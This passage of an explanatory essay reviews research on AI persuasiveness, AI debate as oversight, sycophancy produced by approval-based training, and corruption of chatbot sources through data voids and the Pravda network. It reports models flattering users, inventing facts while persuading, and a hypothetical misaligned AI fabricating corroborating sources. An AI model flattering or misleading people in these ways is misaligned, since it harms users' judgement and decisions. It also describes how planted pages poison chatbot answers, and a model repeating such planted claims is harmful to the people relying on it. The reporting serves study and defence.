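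Stafford counted these results as good news because people were responding to evidence, not psychological tricks. But the models that gave the most evidence were also less accurate. Under most instructions, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 factual claims per conversation, and 78% of its claims were accurate. When told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims, and 62% were accurate. If the totals were 10 and 25, a listener would have gone from hearing about eight true claims and two false ones to about sixteen true and nine or ten false.

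The false claims probably added little to the persuasion. Conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The researchers also told one model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to make information up, and it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Based on these results, Hackenburg and colleagues think the errors are more likely a by-product of producing so many claims. Listeners seem to respond to how much information they get and hardly notice whether it is true. If so, an honest AI system could argue as well as a dishonest one wherever it has enough relevant facts. It would be at a disadvantage on an obscure question with only three known facts, where its opponent could invent another twenty.

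Companies could also make their systems less accurate without meaning to. When the researchers used a second model to pick the replies most likely to persuade, open-source models became 2.3 points more persuasive, and the accurate share of their claims fell by only 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the accurate share of its claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not published how its training of the two versions differed, so we can't tell whether the company gave up accuracy for something users liked.

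These results come from surveys, and Olson points out that the researchers had to pay people to take part. A campaign might struggle to get voters to talk to its chatbot for nine minutes. But participants could have stopped after two exchanges and been paid the same, and on average they stayed for seven. About two fifths of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained a month later.

### When AI systems argue against each other

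Human opponents may not be able to expose an AI that argues for something false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. But a second AI system could argue for the other side. Safety researchers have studied such debates since 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

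Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the participant could question both. In others, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

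The single adviser didn't help, even though true claims had an advantage. When it contradicted participants, 75% of those who were wrong switched to the right answer, while only 51% of those who were right switched to the wrong one. But participants started out right more often than wrong, so the adviser had more right answers to overturn. It overturned 71 of them and corrected 62 wrong ones.

An adviser that is right only half the time is a low standard, and most chatbots do much better on ordinary factual questions. If people had reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 79%, higher than after a debate. An adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have matched the debate. So debate is most useful to people who have no idea whether to trust an AI source, and someone who has found a reliable one would do better to listen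 to it alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve among people who talked to a single adviser arguing for one answer.

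However, there were only two possible answers and about ninety people judged the debates, so 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Debate corrected a misconception for some of these people but did not make them good judges of the topic. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges added nothing to the gain from debate.

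Debate has not helped in every experiment. In the earlier research that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and in one study it helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at picking the right answer. This suggests that debate works largely by giving the judge facts from both sides. If so, it will do little for questions on which the debaters know no more than the judge, or on which nobody has good evidence.

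A busy reader might ask a third AI system to judge the debate, but this is less dependable. Carro and colleagues had several AI models judge debates, with mixed results. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

In both human experiments, the two debaters were copies of the same model, which may be a weakness. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, in debates on subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions that matched the opinions they had given beforehand. If the same is true of factual questions, then whenever a model is wrong about a fact, the copy defending the error will argue more persuasively. Using models from different companies would help only where the models don't share the error.

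Outside the laboratory, the two sides may also be unequal. A drug company could use a better model than the patients' group that opposes it, and spend far more on running that model. The outcome of the debate would then depend partly on who had the better AI. In most cases there is no debate, because a person who asks one chatbot a question hears only one side.

### Whether people will stop listening to arguments

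People who know that AI can argue well for anything might stop changing their minds when they hear a good argument. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and describes it as plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. Experts would have the most to lose, because at present, when an argument convinces them, that is good evidence for its conclusion.

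Suppose a cardiologist finds 60% of sound arguments in her field convincing and 10% of unsound ones. An argument that convinces her should then multiply the odds of its conclusion by six, so a claim she thought 20% likely becomes 60% likely. If AI systems come to write most of the unsound arguments, and she finds 50% of those convincing, a convincing argument should multiply the odds by only 1.2, which raises the same claim from 20% to 23%. She would be right to ignore most arguments that seem convincing, including the sound ones, and medicine would take longer to accept new discoveries. Most people are already in this position on technical subjects, so when a clever stranger out-argues them about vaccines, they are often sensible not to change their minds.

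One reply is that people don't have to treat all arguments alike. They can still be persuaded by a colleague whose judgement they know while being wary of an anonymous text. Politicians already do something like this with technical advisers, who often exaggerate the importance of their own field.

Some evidence suggests that people discount an unreliable AI in this way. In the quiz experiment, people grew less willing to follow Claude from one question to the next when it argued for wrong answers, but their willingness barely fell when it argued for right ones. Liu and colleagues also found that participants who stayed confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it had followed its advice 72.6% of the time before then, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Part of this drop could be a statistical artefact, because the "before" period contains no such act of resistance. But the same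 artefact should have appeared with human persuaders, and it didn't.

Experiments by Jones and colleagues show that how much an AI's record affects its persuasiveness depends on feedback. In one, an AI assistant discussed four puzzles with each participant and was either right about all of them or wrong about all of them. It then argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident in. Among people who had been told the correct answer after each puzzle, the assistant that had always been right talked 67% out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for the assistant that had always been wrong. Among people who had received no feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 38% and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 48%, a difference that could be chance.

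So people can judge how much to trust a speaker if they learn how often that speaker has been right. Without that information, they kept trusting an assistant that had been wrong every time. Their trust started high and fell only when they saw errors, whereas the cardiologist might become too cautious. For now, most people probably give AI arguments too much weight. As the 67% shows, an assistant that has earned people's trust through a good track record can also mislead them more easily if it later argues for something false.

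Judging how far to trust a speaker is also harder when AI has written what they say. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI falsely accuses a trusted adviser of disloyalty. A think-tank report and letters from voters seem to confirm the accusation, but they also come from AI. The politician thinks several independent sources agree, when all of them trace back to one. According to the essay, an objection from a second AI system probably wouldn't settle the matter either. The politician might stop trusting both systems, pick a favourite, or dismiss the dispute as a typical AI mistake. People who distrust AI altogether may also lose out to rivals who work faster because they trust it.

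Forethought suggests a way to stay open to good arguments without trusting whoever makes them. If an AI system breaks its argument into small steps and people check some of them at random, they can be sceptical of whatever it leaves unsupported and still accept the rest. The cardiologist could look up a few of the trials the AI cites and check whether it describes their findings correctly. This would catch invented evidence fairly quickly. Paltering would be much harder to catch, because every trial she looked up would be real and correctly described, and the problem would be the trials the AI had left out.

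## Whether people choose accurate AI or agreeable AI

Even people who can tell which AI sources are accurate might not choose them, because people also like to hear that they are right. The woman with the painkiller would rather keep taking it, which gives a chatbot that says she can an advantage, whether or not its advice is medically sound. Optimists assume that people want accurate answers on questions that matter to them, and people say that they do. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expect from AI.

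*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Agreeing with users doesn't prove sycophancy, since they are often right, but it is harmful when they needed to be corrected.

### What readers do when they know a source is biased

People might choose sources that share their views because they believe those sources are more accurate, as in Gentzkow and colleagues' model, or because they enjoy agreement for its own sake. These motives are hard to tell apart from what people read. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2023) separated them by changing what people knew about a newspaper's bias.

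In the first of two experiments, American voters read that Congress's budget office expected a $15 minimum wage to lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Half then learned that an article in The Boston Herald had reported both figures. The other half learned that an article in the same paper had reported only the job losses, the figure that suited Republicans. Everyone could then sign up for a weekly newsletter of the paper's articles on economic policy. The second experiment used a Republican healthcare plan, and its one-sided article gave only the figure that suited Democrats. About 5,000 people took part across both experiments.

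| Voters | Slant they learned about | Change in how accurate they thought the newsletter was (standard deviations) | Change in sign-ups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | Right | −0.90 | −8.6 |
| Trump voters | Left | −0.54 | −5.2 |
| Biden voters | Left | −0.72 | −2.6 |
| Trump voters | Right | −0.17 | +0.5 |

Sign-ups clearly fell only when the slant went against the reader's own side. About 18% of Biden voters signed up after learning that the reporting was balanced, so a right-wing slant cut their sign-ups nearly in half. The last two changes in the table could be due to chance.

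The third row is the most worrying for optimists, because Biden voters thought the left-leaning newsletter was much less accurate, yet most of those who would have signed up for a balanced one apparently still wanted it. The Trump voters in the last row hardly thought their newsletter less accurate, so their steady demand is weaker evidence about their motives. But neither group's demand rose when the newsletter favoured their side, which suggests that they gave some weight to accuracy. Chopra and colleagues estimate that the desire for accuracy and the desire for agreement matter about equally.

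People have a stronger reason to put accuracy first when a wrong answer could harm them personally. Bad advice about a painkiller could damage a user's kidneys, whereas a slanted account of the minimum wage would do her little harm, because even if it changed her vote, one vote rarely decides an election.

### How training on approval makes AI agreeable

Companies train chatbots partly on people's reactions. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this process mathematically and shows that, to a first approximation, training makes a chatbot more likely to endorse users' beliefs if, and only if, answers that endorse them score higher on average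 than answers that don't.

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a certain false claim 30% of the time before this training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time. In the usual mathematical model of such comparisons, the agreeing answer then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If answers of each kind all get the same score, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

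e^(0.2*k*)

where *k* measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If *k* is 1, the chatbot ends up agreeing 34% of the time. If *k* is 10, it agrees 76% of the time. Had raters preferred the correction 55% of the time, the same strong training would have cut agreement to about 5%.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons between AI answers. When two answers differed in how agreeable they were, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. These figures include many cases in which the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters in one collection favoured agreeable answers by 23 percentage points, while raters in another slightly favoured less agreeable ones. Bhattacharjee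 and colleagues take these results as evidence against the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. A company that trained heavily on a collection favouring agreeable answers could still get a very sycophantic chatbot.

Giving a chatbot information about its user can also make it more sycophantic. When the same team gave 14 models a matching profile of the user just before the question, without further training, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points.

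In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. None of the checks before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the new version was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it.

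### Whether users prefer agreeable AI

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans, comparing AI replies that took a person's side in a personal conflict with replies that didn't. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source 6–9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. After discussing a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

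The other replies in these experiments disapproved of what the person had done, so people may have disliked being told off more than they liked being flattered. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, included a neutral chatbot that laid out several points of view. They had 500 people talk briefly about a personal matter with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. People chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

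People who chose the sycophantic chatbot mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment, people rated the sycophantic and neutral chatbots about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests people wanted company more than they mistook flattery for expertise. However, in a three-week study with 1,364 people, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful and were more willing to act on its advice. They didn't tire of it, and they increasingly felt it understood them.

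Naveed and Fain tested less personal subjects. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and measured how often it answered correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. With instructions to put accuracy before agreement, it was right 81.9% of the time. With no special instructions it was right 59.6% of the time, and with instructions to agree at almost any cost, 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version 3.73 out of 5 for trust on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one. They also rated the accurate version lower for respect and satisfaction.

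The questions in these discussions were matters of opinion, so nobody saw the accurate version proved right. The participants may also have disliked its manner. In a test of eight recent models, *FIGS* (2026) found that an instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model, but made nearly all of them worse at offering support when a user deserved it. Making a candid chatbot warmer may not make people prefer it. Cheng and colleagues compared warm and machine-like wording and found no clear difference in how highly people rated the replies or whether they would come back.

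More flattery doesn't seem to win users either. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary chatbot and the two versions they had told to be sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a larger experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions about money, public policy and other matters. Participants found a chatbot with extra sycophancy slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference could be due to chance. Ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most people like.

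People punish sources for bias they notice, as the newsletter experiments showed, but they may not notice sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased, so someone who wants an unbiased source can still choose a sycophantic one.

### What agreeable AI does to people's judgement

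A sycophantic source can be worse than random evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the hidden rule behind some numbers, which was that they were all even. If someone suspected that the numbers must rise by two, a chatbot that offered 8, 10, 12 would confirm her guess, while a random set such as 4, 30, 16 would refute it. An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Of the people who saw random examples instead, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the share among those who used the ordinary chatbot.

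Conlon and Schwardmann's results were much more favourable to AI. Their ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too, and gave 63% more arguments for whatever the user was leaning towards than against it. It still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, although most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. It also made answers somewhat more accurate on tasks that had a right answer. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed nearly all of the convergence but didn't drive people apart.

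The difference may come from what the chatbots contributed. In the number game, people needed examples that could prove them wrong, and the chatbot didn't provide them. In the decision tasks, the chatbot supplied facts and some counterarguments along with the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose a chatbot approves of 95% of good plans and 60% of bad ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a plan is good by only about 1.6, but its disapproval divides them by 8. A user who knows this can largely ignore its praise and take its objections very seriously. AI advice made decisions converge more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less, perhaps because frequent users had learned to allow for flattery.

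People who allow for an AI system's flattery can still be misled if the facts it presents are slanted. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The experiment varied whether an AI search tool returned material for or against the system, and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the material strongly affected people's opinions, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about ranked-choice voting. When people know little about a subject, the material an AI system finds may therefore influence them more than its flattery does.

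### Why a market might not reward accuracy

Suppose an accurate AI system is worth 10 to a user and costs 7 to supply, while an inaccurate one is worth 2 and costs 1. Half the systems on sale are accurate. If users can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Suppliers of accurate systems would lose 1 on every sale, so they withdraw. Only inaccurate systems remain, and the price falls to 2, although users would have paid 8 or 9 for a system they knew was accurate. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars.

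Even an imperfect test can keep the accurate system on sale. If a test classifies 80% of systems correctly, those that pass are worth 8.4 on average and those that fail are worth 3.6. An accurate system has an 80% chance of passing, so its supplier can expect 0.8 × 8.4 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 7.44, which covers the cost. If the test is right less than 75% of the time, the supplier still withdraws the accurate system.

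But no test helps if users value agreement for its own sake. Suppose the inaccurate system agrees with everything its user says, and she would pay 3 for that agreement. Both systems sell at cost. The accurate one is worth 10 to her and its price is 7, so she would gain 3. The agreeable one is worth 2 plus the 3 for agreement, and its price is 1, so she would gain 4 and chooses it even though she knows it is inaccurate.

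Agreeable AI is less tempting when its errors affect people's work. A programmer whose code doesn't run, or an accountant who has to correct a client's tax return, loses far more from a wrong answer than flattery is worth. Employers and other professional buyers also ask enough questions to make it worthwhile to test which system is more accurate. A hospital group whose staff ask 100,000 questions about medicines a year would get 10,000 fewer wrong answers from a 90% accurate system than from an 80% accurate one, and would need to check only about eighty answers to tell the two apart. A household that asks fifty questions a year would avoid only five wrong answers, and would have to check more answers than it gets in a year.

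The public will benefit from what hospitals and employers demand if everyone gets the same product, because medical knowledge added to a model is available to all its users. Sycophancy is easier to vary between customers. Naveed and Fain's four versions all scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions, and differed so much under pressure only because of their instructions. A company could therefore sell a candid assistant to hospitals and an agreeable one to everybody else without training a second model.

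### Whether sycophancy is falling

A company's reputation can also suffer if its chatbot flatters too much. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) links the decision to users' complaints, and OpenAI says it was monitoring user feedback when it decided to act. The company promised to test future models for sycophancy before launch and to block a release if the results were bad. Public pressure therefore probably helped remove an extreme case of sycophancy.

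It is much less clear that ordinary sycophancy has fallen. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading ones from 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that average sycophancy scores rose from 1.43 to 1.83, then fell to 1.48.

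Some cruder forms of sycophancy have become rarer. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that leading models now show almost no sycophancy on an older set of tests but still flatter people about their personal conflicts in another test, though the samples were small. *FIGS* used longer conversations and tested a range of models, including some as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models were often sycophantic unless told to prioritise accuracy.

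So companies know an inexpensive way to reduce sycophancy, but their users give them little reason to use it. People complained about GPT-4o because its flattery was obvious. They are unlikely to complain about a chatbot that favors their plan more subtly, for example by giving five reasons for it and three against, unless somebody publishes sycophancy scores that show how one-sided the chatbot is.

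## How AI systems pass on misleading sources

A chatbot that never flatters anyone can still mislead people if it relies on bad material. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain used a joke to test whether reliable AI sources stay reliable, as optimists assume, when others try to corrupt the material they use. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain describes spending 20 minutes on a page about the best hot-dog eaters in tech journalism, published on Germain's own website. The page led both systems to tell people that Germain could eat more hot dogs than any other tech journalist. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had searched for the topic, so the page had almost no competition.

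### From a false page to an AI answer

A false claim published online can reach a chatbot in two ways. The chatbot's developer may include the page in the text it trains a model on, or the chatbot may find the page through a web search while preparing an answer. Search can pass on the claim quickly, but the developer can stop this by blocking the website. Training takes longer, but its effect is harder to reverse because the claim becomes part of the model.

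Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and asked them about the facts those documents misstated. The models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time, but their choices in a game that depended on the same facts changed much less. Further training on true documents restored the correct answers without undoing the change in the choices. Someone who tests a retrained model only with factual questions could therefore miss that the false documents still affect its choices.

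A chatbot that searches the web then has to select a few of the pages it finds. Thousands of pages discuss common painkillers, so a single false one is unlikely to decide the answer when the woman asks about hers. But if she asks about a herbal supplement that came out last month, the seller may have written every page about it. Researchers call a topic a *data void* when little good material about it exists online and poor material dominates the search results.

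Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how easily someone can exploit data voids. They set up 56 voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, and nearly all of these used its content as well as linking to it. Only 26.8% of the answers that used the content warned the reader about it, so roughly 22% of all answers passed it on without a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly, if at all. These rates apply when someone has already persuaded the user to look up the planted topic, and they would be far lower for ordinary questions.

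Someone can paste an AI system's answer into a blog post or an encyclopedia article, where another AI system can find it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited a network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda. Content from the network also appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, which did not mention the network's links to Russia.

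AI systems often accept what other AI systems have written. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulated social networks in which models wrote posts about things that don't exist. When asked for recommendations after reading such posts, Claude Opus 5 recommended the nonexistent thing 15.3% of the time, GPT-5.5 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65.0%. When the models searched again before answering, the rates fell by no more than about five percentage points.

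This kind of recycling can make false claims more or less common by chance. Suppose an AI system repeatedly answers a question by repeating a randomly chosen page on the topic, and somebody publishes each answer as a new page. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The false share of the pages stays the same on average, but in any one case it can rise or fall a long way. If a topic starts with one true page and one false page, the false share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. If it starts with fifty true pages and one false one, the chance that the false share settles above 10% is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Recycling is therefore most dangerous in data voids, where few pages exist and chance can turn the only false page into the majority view.

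### Why fluent wording hides weak sources

Search results give readers some clues about the quality of the sources. Someone who looks up a supplement and sees two blogs, a forum and the seller's own shop can see that the results include nothing from a doctor or regulator. A chatbot combines the same four pages into one answer, in the same tone it would use to summarise a medical textbook.

The wording can also make a claim's source seem better than it is. When researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point. As NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) explains, Le Point had never reported this, and the claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth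 paragraph of its answer.

Links to sources help only people who open them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that Google's AI summaries cite credible sources, but that nearly one in nine of the summaries' claims isn't supported by those sources. According to NPR, most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

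### A public service before a referendum

Iceland scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but editorially independent service at the University of Iceland, planned to use AI to answer the public's questions about the EU. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested the system before its launch.

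Einarsson and colleagues generated 287 questions about the debate and had the system, which runs on Google's Gemini models, answer each one twice. For one answer, it could use only the service's own archive of about 670 articles that experts wrote between 2011 and 2013. For the other, it searched the open web, with instructions to prefer authoritative sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Five social science students with a background in European affairs, whom the researchers call domain experts, then graded the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

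| | Curated archive | Open web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Accurate, among those that answered it | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, among those that answered it | 87% | 72% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined, usually because they thought it untrustworthy. They mostly objected to partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and second-hand reports where an original document was available. But the average answer cited almost six sources, and the reviewers flagged only about one source in ten. Many of the 65 answers therefore relied mainly on sources that nobody objected to.

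Reviewers applied different tests to the archive and the web, so the 6% and 35% figures don't show how much more trustworthy the archive is. They could flag archive articles, which editors had already approved, only as out of date, and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Most flags also reflected one reviewer's opinion, as two reviewers independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in EU affairs may lean towards the EU.

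The comparison of coverage is more reliable. When the archive had nothing on a question, the system usually reported this instead of making up an answer. At the rates in the table, 100 questions to the archive would produce about 43 accurate answers, 5 inaccurate ones and 52 failures to answer, while web search would produce about 78 accurate answers, 14 inaccurate ones and 8 failures. Web search is better for a voter who would otherwise learn nothing, but the archive is better for one who would act on whatever she reads or who can ask somebody else. A service could also combine the two by answering from the archive where possible and searching the web for the rest. Einarsson and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the web search also draws on the archive.

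The study also measured how well fluent wording hides bad sources. Among web answers with a source that a reviewer thought unfit, 73% read well in Icelandic, compared with 83% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. By Bayes' rule, a reader who knows that 35% of the answers contain such a source should lower her estimate only to about 32% for an answer that reads well. Learning that a reviewer judged the answer nearly fit to publish would lower her estimate more, from 35% to about 24%.

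Telling a system which sources to use may have little effect. In a separate test, Einarsson and colleagues removed the list of recommended websites from the system's instructions, and the share of its citations that went to those sites fell from 21% to 12%. The most-cited website in the reviewed web answers was an Icelandic fact-checking project that uses language models to collect and classify material about the referendum. Reviewers flagged 10% of its citations, about the average. The study's questions came from that project's material, so its pages were unusually likely to match them.

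RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, did not appear among the citations in the 287 web answers. In the test of the list, run a few days apart with the same model and questions, RÚV was cited 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The main known difference was that the system had to return its citations in a structured format in the list test. RÚV's absence from the web answers looks like evidence of political bias, but it may be an accident. If such a small change can determine whether a country's main broadcaster is cited, voters have little hope of predicting which sources an answer will use.

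### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to corrupt AI sources on a large scale is the Pravda network, which is separate from the old Soviet newspaper. It has few readers. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that some of the network's pages get about 1,000 visitors a month, compared with more than 14.4 million for the Russian state channel RT. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report that the network still published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and conclude that its intended audience is chatbots. They also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by spreading their narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

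Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NewsGuard's audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, named the suspected strategy "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got very different results from NewsGuard's in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In April 2025 they put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually without endorsing the site's claims. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged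 the claim as disinformation.

Their strongest evidence comes from comparing types of questions. Three of the 13 questions concerned broad claims that well-known media had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to these linked to Pravda. The other ten concerned narrow claims, such as details about supposed biological laboratories that only Pravda sites had covered, and about 11% of the 320 answers to these linked to Pravda. If the number of articles had changed chatbots' answers in general, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to the broad questions too. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute most of the effect to data voids.

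This is good evidence that volume alone doesn't get propaganda into answers on well-covered subjects, although 13 questions is a small sample. It is weaker evidence that answers are safe from manipulation, because someone who invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia also creates a data void. No honest journalist would have written about a laboratory that doesn't exist. Guerra and colleagues showed that one page can then be enough to influence answers. The other 3.6 million articles may be mostly wasted, or they may raise the chance that someone asks a question that no other source has answered.

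Dougan's remark shows that at least one propagandist hoped to influence AI. The network's tiny readership could reflect that aim, or it could mean that the network pays for quantity and has failed to find readers. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets.

Their test covered what chatbots said in 2025, and later models could still learn from the articles in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers train on, held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab, which investigates influence campaigns, says this will almost certainly skew future models. But each monthly release contains about two billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up only 0.002%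 of it. They could still affect what models learn about subjects that few other pages cover.

DFRLab also looked for older propaganda in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. When DFRLab gave it the opening of a 2023 RT article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the text almost word for word, so it had evidently trained on the article. The test doesn't show whether the model would tell a user the article was true. DFRLab found no trace in the model of a different Russian operation, although the Common Crawl web archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Developers can also remove propaganda before training, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing with the Pravda network's sites.

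### What the audits measure

In January 2026, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims in the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). NewsGuard picks claims that it knows to be false and spreading, so this is not a general error rate. If one in a hundred of a person's questions concerned such a claim, a 28% failure rate would mean about three of these falsehoods per thousand answers. NewsGuard also sells reliability ratings of news sites, so it has a commercial interest in concern about unreliable ones. Its results are still evidence, but this interest is a reason to want its full list of questions.

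A chatbot's score also depends on whether it declines questions when it is uncertain, because declining keeps it from repeating a falsehood but also from correcting one. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the chatbots had stopped declining NewsGuard's questions and often used web search to answer them. Some answers improved, but the chatbots also cited unreliable outlets and sometimes mistook Russian imitations of established newspapers for the real ones.

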